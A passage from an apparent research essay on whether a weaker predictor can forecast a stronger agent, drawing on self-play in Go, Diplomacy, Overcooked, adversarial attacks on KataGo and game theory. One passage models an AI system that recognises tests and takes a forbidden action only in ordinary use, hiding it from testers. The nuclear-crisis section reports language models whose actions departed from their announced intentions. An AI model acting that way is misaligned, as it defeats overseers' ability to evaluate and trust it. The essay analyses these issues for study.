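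The reply holds only if the agent can't affect anything outside the game. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a noughts and crosses program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Nothing suggests that AlphaGo Zero could have done anything like this, and a list of legal moves was enough to describe its options. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that can write software, spend money and persuade people.

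## Treating the opponent as a copy of oneself

A player who looks ahead needs some idea of which legal move the opponent will choose. Self-play programs use their own network to predict this.

### Where the opponent's replies come from

AlphaGo Zero's search alternates between the two players as it follows a line of play. On the opponent's turns it uses the same network and formula as on its own, but scores positions from the opponent's side. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that this makes sense in self-play, because the opponent is the same program. The search in effect predicts an opponent that plays to win and evaluates positions exactly as well as the learner does.

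Suppose the program can play A or B. Move B is worth 0.1 to the program whatever the opponent does. After A, the opponent can reply with X or Y. Y forces a win for the opponent, but the network's evaluation doesn't reflect this.

| Reply to A | Network's probability | Network's value for the program | True value for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.02 | 0.6 | −1 |

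If 100 simulations go through A, about 99 of them continue with X, which looks both more likely and better for the opponent. The average value of A is then

(99 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6) / 100 ≈ 0.50

This is well above 0.1, so the program plays A and loses to anyone who finds Y. If the network had valued Y correctly, one simulation of Y would have led the search to choose it in most later simulations, and A's estimated value would have fallen far below B's. A much longer search might also find that Y beats A by following Y far enough, but only one simulation in a hundred tries Y.

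Self-play does little to correct this mistake. The copy also overlooks Y, so it replies with X and usually loses, which makes A look like a good move. Random noise may occasionally lead the copy to try Y, but that helps only if it also finds the right moves afterwards. The prediction that the opponent will play X is therefore correct in nearly every training game, but it fails against an outside opponent who sees far enough ahead to play Y.

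### When a player can do without a forecast

The copy assumption has a good defence in Go and chess. Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and a strong enough player of such a game doesn't need to forecast the opponent.

A pair of strategies, s₁ and s₂, is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Let V(s₁, s₂) be the first player's average result, so that the second player's is −V(s₁, s₂). If the second player switches to any other strategy t, the definition gives

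−V(s₁, t) ≤ −V(s₁, s₂)

and therefore

V(s₁, t) ≥ V(s₁, s₂)

The right-hand side is the value of the game. The first player gets at least this much against any opponent, however clever, without knowing anything about t. In the example above, a player who reasoned this way would choose B, which is safe against every reply.

The opponent's mistakes can only help such a player. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny game. A program predicts a reward of 3 because it assumes that a person will reply well, but the person replies badly and the program gets 7.

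Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. A program could therefore learn to beat every human player without learning how any of them thinks, since an equilibrium strategy guarantees a result without determining which move a particular opponent will make.

Real networks only approximate an equilibrium. If the second player could gain up to ε by switching strategy, the first player's guarantee drops by ε, which researchers call exploitability. Exploitability can be large even in a superhuman program. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA scored 78 percent against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. The researchers then held DORA fixed and trained a copy of its networks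 purely to beat it. The retrained copy won 90.5 percent of the time.

The guarantee does not hold with partners, because the proof relies on one player's loss being the other's gain. When two players share a reward, a mistake by one lowers the reward for both. In Carroll and colleagues' cooperative version of the tiny game, the program chooses a plan that would earn 8 points with the person's help, but the person does something else and both get 1, the lowest possible score. The proof also fails with three or more players, since a change by one can hurt a second and benefit a third.

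### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the copy assumption on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns the pair 20 points. There were five kitchens. Some were so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way, and in others they had to pass ingredients over a counter.

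One kind of agent trained by self-play, another in a population of three agents that trained with one another, and a third with a model of human play. The researchers made that model by behaviour cloning from half of the games they had recorded, about 16 per kitchen. They used the other half to make a separate model that stood in for a person in tests.

The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in.

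The researchers then recruited 60 people online and had each of them play all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens, and in the remaining two it did about as well as the better of the other agents. Its lead across all five was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the population). This analysis left out 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

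The study also directly tested how well each network predicted what the people would do next. The imitation models did reasonably well, but the self-play networks did badly, often giving almost no probability to the action the person took. The researchers had to treat every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the loss from overflowing.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Real people learned to work around these habits, which may be why the self-play agent did less badly with them than with the stand-in.

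The self-play networks predicted the people poorly because the people played differently from the agents. The people weren't smarter than the agents by any measure in the experiment.

Training with a human model may help only because the model is erratic and exposes the agent to more situations, though Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. They did suggest that self-play across many kitchens might force agents to learn conventions that people share. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives this idea some support. Its method, which varies both the kitchens and the self-play partners, outperformed earlier methods when paired with imitation models of people in the original five kitchens.

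Training with varied partners helps only if their behavior includes what the stranger will do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a pool of self-play partners that had all learned to make onion soup because tomato soup took more moves. An agent trained with this pool disrupted the plans of a person who wanted to make tomato soup.

### Seven players in Diplomacy

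In full Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players give orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk. An attack often needs support from another unit, and the support works only if it exactly matches the attacker's order. Players who want to help each other therefore have to guess each other's orders from shared habits.

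Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA from random weights. On each turn, it used its own networks to propose orders for all seven players and computed an approximate equilibrium among them. The networks then learned to predict the result, much as in expert iteration.

The researchers tested it against SearchBot, an earlier program that combined search with networks trained on human games. They also built a "human-start" program, which began with networks trained on human games. Self-play improved its evaluation of positions, but its candidate orders still came from the original network. In each test, one copy of a program played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

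| Program playing alone | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot could barely compete among DORAs. The program that started from human games did very well among SearchBots, whose play was also based on human games, but badly among DORAs.

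Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again with the same method but a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5 percent when playing against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2 percent against six of the first. The researchers suggest that each run settled into a different equilibrium, which works well only among players who follow it. Training with the same algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that two programs will play alike.

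The scores don't measure prediction alone, since a program could also lose because it plays badly. But lack of skill is a poor explanation for the two DORA runs, because whichever run held six of the seven seats did better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a later project by some of the same researchers, again started by imitating human players and used a form of self-play that stays close to human play.

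### A weak Go program that beat KataGo

Self-play should be most reliable in two-player zero-sum games such as Go. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, and with 4,096 simulations per move it was much stronger than the best human players. They trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

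The attacker ran only 600 simulations per move. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096, and 72 percent of 50 games against KataGo running 10 million. But it played Go poorly in general and lost to human amateurs.

It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, and then capturing the group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The mistake resembles the example with moves A and B, where the search didn't explore a reply because the network misjudged it. Copies that misjudge rings in the same way are unlikely to exploit this mistake when they play each other.

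The attacker also predicted its opponent's moves in an unusual way. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network on the position and sampled a move from the resulting probabilities. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, because the attacker can run the network on any position but cannot see its weights.

An earlier attacker, which beat KataGo in a different way, won much more often when it forecast KataGo's replies accurately. Against KataGo with eight simulations per move, it won 15 percent of games when it forecast replies from KataGo's network alone, and 88 percent when it ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. The full search gives a perfect forecast, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses.

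In this case, a weak player predicted the moves of a much stronger one by running part of the stronger player's program. The ring attacker was much less effective without its opponent's network. When it used KataGo's network to predict the replies of two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

Training the attacker with access to the network exposed the blind spot, but a skilled person could exploit it without that access. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

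### Defences against newly trained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions that contained these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the new version when that version used 4,096 simulations per move.

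*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's wins when the defender used 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Some self-play games start from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn | 42% |
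| A vision transformer, a different type of network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. The defended programs also handled attacks they had trained on well, but they failed against variants of the ring that look only slightly different to a person and are no harder for a person to stop.

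Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may explore too little to ever correct a faulty rule for judging when stones are safe. Their vision transformer made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the usual network design isn't the cause, but they accept that the cause might be deep learning more generally. They propose training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, but did not test either.

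Later work has not settled the matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of network layer and cut their measure of the attack's success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. They measured this on 24 games by the original attacker and did not train a new attacker against their network, the test that earlier defences failed. Both networks they compared had learned from human games, so the weakness can arise without self-play, perhaps because human games also contain few of these rings.

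According to KataGo's training log, its main run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. But the log contains no results against ring attacks. It also includes a warning that the ratings may be slightly inflated, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.

### Language models that forecast their opponents

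The attacker's forecasts of KataGo came from KataGo's own network, so it never had to work out what kind of player it was facing. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates these two abilities in language models. The models play repeated hide-and-seek against simple programs. In each round, both players choose one of two actions, and the seeker wins if the choices match. Some opponents follow fixed habits, while others estimate what the model will do next and respond to that. The researchers know each opponent's true probability of choosing each action, so they can check a forecast before the opponent acts.

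Success in the game did not require good forecasts. Training on recommended actions improved the results of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, against one of the more sophisticated opponents. But the model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have gotten by always giving each action a probability of one half.

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen directly on the opponents' action probabilities. Its error was 0.012 when it was given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 on the same decisions when it had only the history of the game. Leaving this description out of half the training examples lowered the error on a new set of games without descriptions to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model always trained with them. However, forecasts of the simplest kind of belief-tracking opponent got worse.

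OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, showed a similar gap. It chose the best action in 66.7 percent of 54 decisions from the history alone, and in 96.3 percent when the researchers told it what the opponent currently expected it to do. When it had to estimate those expectations itself, it was less accurate than a constant guess. However, it could usually calculate an opponent's action probabilities almost perfectly when given the opponent's exact rules. Newer models may be better at inferring expectations, but these opponents were simple programs, and a smarter agent's expectations would probably be harder to infer.

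*EpiAgent* (2026) uses self-play to train language models to guess the other player's private information, such as a card in a simplified form of poker. The model earns a reward when its guess helps predict what it observes next, so training needs no labels that reveal the hidden information. The method improved both the guesses and the play in the poker game and in a bargaining game.

During self-play training, one language model controls both players. It learns what a bid or an offer reveals about a player who reasons as it does, but a stranger with the same card might bet differently.

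## Predicting an agent that does not want to be predicted

AlphaGo Zero's search uses its network's predictions to look for good moves, and it gains nothing by making its choices hard for the network to predict. Stockfish's output likewise did not depend on whether the transformers that learned from it could predict it. Other agents gain or lose by being predictable. A teacher that wants its pupil to succeed can choose actions the pupil will find easy to copy, while an opponent that would lose by being predictable can choose actions to avoid being predicted.

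### A teacher that makes itself easy to copy

Christiano's "meeting halfway" is a way to train an AI system by imitation when it can't copy everything its teacher does. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes it with three characters. Hugh is a person who can do the task, Arthur is the AI system learning it, and Eva is a second AI system that examines the results and guesses who produced them.

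1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which attempt was Hugh's, and learns from the answer.
3. Arthur adjusts its behaviour to look more like Hugh's. It has no other information about what the task is.
4. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to look more like Arthur's, but he must still complete the task.

The method assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Hugh always succeeds, so if Eva ends up unable to tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur must be succeeding too.

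Hugh's adjustments matter because an imitator can waste its effort on the wrong part of a demonstration. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars it can't get and scores very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. If Hugh stops collecting stars, Eva has to look for another difference, and Arthur can learn from the rest of his play. Hugh can only do this if he can understand the criteria Eva uses to identify him as human.

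Arthur may end up less capable than either he or Hugh was before training. He can learn only the ways of doing the task that both of them can manage, which Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method can't teach Arthur to move at all. Christiano suggests that a further process could build Arthur's abilities up from the intersection, but he is unsure how often that would work.

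A much smarter agent could help a predictor in the same way, by keeping to actions the predictor can follow. The predictor's accuracy would rise, but only for the restricted behaviour. A chess master who avoids long sacrifices while teaching a beginner is easier to predict in those lessons, but the beginner learns little about what the master would play in a tournament.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest case of an agent resisting prediction. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first player wins a point from the second; otherwise, the second wins a point from the first. The first player acts as the predictor and shows the side it expects the second to show, so it wins the point when its prediction is correct.

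If the other player, the agent, shows heads with probability q, the predictor should always guess the likelier side. Its accuracy is then the larger of q and 1 − q, and the agent's average loss per round is

2 · max(q, 1 − q) − 1

An agent that shows heads 60 percent of the time lets the predictor be right 60 percent of the time, and loses 0.2 points a round on average. The loss is zero only when q is one half.

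Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and the predictor guesses heads with probability g. The chance of a correct guess is

½ · g + ½ · (1 − g) = ½

The g cancels out. More intelligence, more data or a complete copy of the agent's program could change only g, so none of them helps unless the predictor can also see how the coin will land. This holds only if heads and tails are equally likely after every possible history, not just equally frequent overall. An agent that alternates between heads and tails shows each side half the time, but a predictor would soon be right in every round.

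Top-move accuracy is misleading here. If the agent chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, a predictor that gives heads a probability of one half has the agent's strategy exactly right, but its guess is still wrong half the time.

A predictor that guesses by tossing a coin will be right half the time, on average, against an agent of any ability. A predictor that follows a fixed rule has no such guarantee. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives, in a footnote, a recipe for defeating any rule that turns the history of play into a probability for the next move. When the rule makes heads more likely than tails, the agent shows tails, and otherwise it shows heads. The rule's probability is then wrong by at least one half in every round. To do this, the agent has to work out what the rule will forecast, which should be easiest for an agent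 much smarter than the predictor.

### Can two players learn to predict each other?

No forecasting rule works against every opponent, but a player might still learn to predict the opponents it is likely to meet. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this happens. In its model, the players play the same game repeatedly. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. If each player's initial beliefs are compatible with the strategy the other has chosen, both learn to predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

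Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's actual strategy some probability w above zero. The player's forecasts are a weighted mixture of what all the possible strategies would do, so for any sequence of the opponent's moves

P(moves under the mixture) ≥ w · P(moves under the true strategy)

Taking logarithms shows that the player's total loss is at most log(1/w) greater than that of a forecaster who knew the strategy from the start. If the strategy's initial probability w was one in a million, this limit is 13.8. The limit covers the whole game, so in a long game nearly all the forecasts have to be close to the truth.

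This seems to help a predictor facing a smarter agent, because w can be tiny, but getting w above zero is difficult. Nachbar shows that reasonable beliefs can give the truth zero weight. In his example of matching pennies, each player believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some weight. One best response for the player who wants to match is to pick a side in the first round and then keep showing whatever the opponent showed in that round. The other player's best response is to keep showing the opposite of what the first player showed in the first round. Neither strategy is among the three that the players thought possible.

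Suppose both players show heads in the first round. The matching player keeps showing heads, while the other switches to tails and stays there. After seeing heads and then tails, the matching player rules out "always heads" and "always tails" and concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. It keeps giving tails a probability of one half, even though the opponent shows tails every time. Because it believes heads and tails are equally good choices, it has no reason to switch, and it loses every round after the first.

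Adding more strategies to the list does not solve the problem, because a player who can learn to predict a wider range of opponents needs a more complicated strategy to exploit those predictions, and that strategy may again be missing from the opponent's list. Nachbar's theorem covers any list that treats the players and their actions even-handedly and includes some strategies that never randomise. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every strategy on such a list and also to find a best response on it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result. Nachbar concludes that careful, open-minded beliefs are not enough to guarantee successful prediction, but he does not claim that prediction must fail or is even likely to.

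### Rational players with private payoffs

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a stronger conclusion that holds whatever the players believe and however they learn. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are treats like an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Both players are perfectly rational, so they randomise only when two actions are exactly equal in value.

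Suppose that player B, who wants the coins to differ, values winning with tails at 1.02 and winning with heads at 1, and loses 1 whenever the coins match. If B expects player A to show heads with probability one half, heads is worth 0 to B on average and tails is worth 0.01. B therefore shows tails for certain. B would toss a coin only if its forecast of A were exactly

p = 2 / 4.02 ≈ 0.4975

B has no reason to forecast exactly that number. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B can hold only finitely many forecasts. But B's valuations can be any numbers within some range, so the probability that B's forecast exactly matches the number is zero. The same is true of A.

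Each player therefore picks a side with certainty, and good forecasts would have to be nearly certain too. But in every round at least one player must forecast badly. If A expects tails and shows tails, and B predicts this, B will show heads, which makes A's forecast wrong.

That argument is for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends the result to players who also care about later rounds, under these assumptions:

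- The underlying game has two players and is zero-sum, and every equilibrium of it uses all the available actions.
- Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount that only its owner learns.
- The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from the actions they see.

For almost all payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not fall to zero. Play also does not approach a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so they may still be accurate in many rounds.

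The theorem requires perfect rationality in a very strict sense. If B didn't mind giving up 0.01 points, it could toss a coin anyway, and the argument would no longer apply. The theorem also doesn't cover a predictor that can read its opponent's program. It leaves open which player fails to predict the other, so a strong player might foresee every move of a weak one while the weak one never learns to predict the strong one.

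Foster and Young's result also concerns the players in a game, not spectators. They point out that an observer may find regularities where the players can't predict each other. In matching pennies, if both players assume that the other's past frequencies will continue and play their best response, their long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. A spectator could forecast those frequencies well, and the players can't react to forecasts that stay secret.

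### Ways around the impossibility results

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, answers Nachbar by weakening the requirement on what players must be able to learn. To reach equilibrium, they only need to be able to learn optimal play, not everything the opponent might do. This is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where both players gain by making compatible choices.

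*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on this to prove that AI agents will eventually play close to an equilibrium if they update their beliefs about each other, get better at responding to those beliefs, and start with beliefs that contain a grain of truth. Kang tested this in five repeated games with a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, but each agent played against a copy of itself.

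Kang's proof excludes games in which every player does worse if their action is foreseen, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. In matching pennies, a player whose action the opponent foresees gets −1, while a player who tosses a coin gets 0 on average. The guarantee therefore does not cover the games in which players have the most reason to resist prediction.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) covers matching pennies. It constructs a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. The construction uses a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids Nachbar's theorem because some of the random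 strategies in the set have no non-random counterpart in the set. It avoids Foster and Young's theorem because payoffs can't shift by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

Players with these beliefs do learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues note that in matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up approximately tossing fair coins. Each player has learned the other's strategy but still guesses the next side correctly only half the time. The oracle is also far from a practical forecasting method. A computer can approximate it ever more closely but can't calculate how close it has come.

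### What a weaker predictor can still secure

A predictor that can't model its opponent may have several simple forecasting rules, such as "the agent will repeat its last move". Even when it is not known which rule will work best, a standard method lets the predictor do almost as well as the best rule, whatever the opponent does.

The method keeps a weight for each rule. A rule that has made m mistakes has weight

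exp(−η · m)

where η is a small constant. The predictor then guesses heads with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the rules that forecast heads. With K rules and N rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that

expected mistakes − mistakes of the best rule ≤ (ln K)/η + ηN/8

The proof follows the total weight, W, which starts at K. Each round, ln W falls by at least η times the predictor's chance of a mistake, minus η²/8. The predictor therefore can't make many mistakes without the total weight becoming small. But the total is never less than the weight of the best rule, which is exp(−η · m*) if that rule has made m* mistakes. Combining the two facts gives the bound. Its right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / N), which turns it into

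√(N ln K / 2)

For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152 mistakes more than the best rule makes. If the best rule was right 70 percent of the time, it made 3,000 mistakes, so the predictor can expect at most about 3,152, for an accuracy of about 68.5 percent. With a million rules instead of 100, the bound rises only to about 263.

The guarantee holds however intelligent the opponent is. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) treats the task as a game against an adversary that sees the predictor's probability before choosing the outcome. Its slightly looser bound still holds, provided the adversary can't see the predictor's random guess in advance. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves that no method can do much better when there are many rules and rounds, because for any method, some sequence of outcomes forces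 nearly this many extra mistakes.

But the bound only compares the predictor with its own rules. If the best rule is right half the time, the bound allows 5,152 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while a predictor that tossed a coin would make only 5,000 on average. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when outcomes are random in this way, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, so none can do better than a coin toss.

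Some rules will do better than that by luck. With 100 unrelated rules, the luckiest would typically make about 4,875 mistakes against a coin-tossing opponent. The predictor would make about 125 more mistakes than that rule, close to the limit of 152, even though the coin tosses had no pattern it could have used.

The bound also takes the opponent's moves as given. A rule may have been right 70 percent of the time because the predictor was not following it. If the predictor had relied on that rule from the start, a resisting agent might have noticed and changed its play.

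### Resistance without randomising

Chess and Go players can see the whole board and take turns, so perfect play in these games doesn't require randomising. A player with a winning move can announce it in advance and still win. This fits with the equilibrium guarantee, which holds even if the opponent knows the strategy.

A chess player can still be hard to predict without playing worse moves. If three moves are equally good, choosing among them at random limits a predictor's top-move accuracy in that position to one third. Surprise can also help real players because they are imperfect. They might keep a new opening idea out of their recorded games until an important match, or steer towards positions that the opponent is likely to misjudge.

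Keeping an idea in reserve works by distorting the record that a predictor learns from. An AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use could do this to its testers, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of tests, takes some forbidden action at rate a in those tests, and takes it at rate b both in the other tests and in ordinary use. The testers will observe a rate of

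r · a + (1 − r) · b

If a system recognises 80 percent of tests, never takes the action in them and takes it 10 percent of the time otherwise, the observed rate is 2 percent, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the 2 percent more precisely. Even testers who knew that the system never takes the action in tests it recognises would also need to know what share of tests it recognises, because an observed rate of 2 percent is compatible with any rate in ordinary use from 2 to 100 percent. The system might be quite easy to predict for someone who could see the cues it uses to recognise tests.

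An AI system's owner can make it harder to predict, even if the system itself does not want to be unpredictable. Distillation works best with many outputs and with the teacher's probabilities for each token. A company that sells access to a model can limit the number of queries and return only the finished text. If estimating one probability to within five percentage points takes about 400 samples, a limit of 10,000 queries would allow about 25 such estimates.

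### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have also had to forecast rivals that could gain by misleading them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each side forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 points. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their point values.

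| Forecasting model | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne considers the models generally accurate. Measuring their errors against the full length of the ladder makes them look a little more accurate than they were, because the models' average action was only between 78 and 200 points, depending on the model and the type of game. Still, each model's predictions were within 50 points more often than not.

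The announcements did not reliably predict what a rival would do. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which made it look trustworthy. Once a crisis became nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall, and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

The most damaging errors came in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight. The median of its highest step in each game was 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one.

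In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 had spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725 points). In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950 points). Simulated accidents then raised both actions to full nuclear war, under a rule that sometimes moved a nuclear action up by as many as three steps. No forecaster could have foreseen these accidents.

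Claude made a similar mistake one turn before the end of a 12-turn game. It was far ahead on territory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 may not have planned this as a deception. Its stated reasons in the first of these games were that it was losing and had almost no time left. Its rivals also knew about the deadline, and might have forecast better by considering what a losing player would do on the last turns instead of relying on GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

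These models misjudged each other at decisive moments even though there was no large gap in ability between them. Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four.

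## Predicting a stronger agent that was never sampled

An agent's past behaviour can be a poor guide to its future behaviour if the record is short, comes from the wrong situations or is meant to mislead. A predictor could avoid these problems by not using the record. If it can improve itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, it might keep improving until it reasons as well as the agent. It could then work out what it would do in the agent's place and predict that.

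This is the strongest reply to the objections so far. It works only if the predictor becomes as good as the agent and good players choose the same moves. Through self-play, a program can start from random moves and surpass every human player at Go, but that doesn't establish how much good players agree.

### Human moves predicted without human games

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but its network learned to predict about half of professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on amateurs' games.

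| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | Amateur games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A random guess would match a professional's move less than 1 percent of the time in most positions, so self-play alone produced most of the accuracy that training on human examples did. Professionals and AlphaGo Zero both play to win under the same rules, and many positions probably have a move that any competent player would choose.

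The human-trained network still predicted the professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, although AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within a day of starting to train. The five-percentage-point lead in accuracy probably comes from human habits that winning at Go doesn't require. A network trained on the professionals' own games might have had a larger lead.

The last column shows the mean squared error of each network's forecast of who would win. Lower is better, and always giving both players an even chance would score 0.25. AlphaGo Zero did better according to the table of results, although the manuscript's text states the reverse. The comparison favours AlphaGo Zero somewhat, because the human-trained network's training gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop the network from memorising them. Even so, playing well seems to have helped AlphaGo Zero more with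 judging who was ahead than with predicting the next move.

These figures come from the easy direction, because AlphaGo Zero ended up far stronger than the professionals whose moves it was predicting.

A self-play network kept getting stronger after it stopped improving at predicting professionals' moves. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and tracked how often the network's preferred move matched the one played in 1,000 professional games. The match rate reached about 46 percent after 8 percent of the training and then stayed there. By the end of training, the program won 60 percent of its games against an earlier version that had beaten four top professionals 20–0.

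The network began with random weights, so it must have been weaker than the professionals for part of the climb to 46 percent. Its progress during that part supports the reply, but it is unclear how much of the climb came before the network reached professional strength.

### Weaker players and stronger programs

Tian and colleagues also tested the hard case, comparing a weaker program's moves with a stronger one's. They took moves from the new program's self-play games during the first third of its training and checked how often these matched the choices of the earlier version, which came from a separate training run. The new program was still weaker at that stage, since it reached the earlier version's strength about two thirds of the way through its training.

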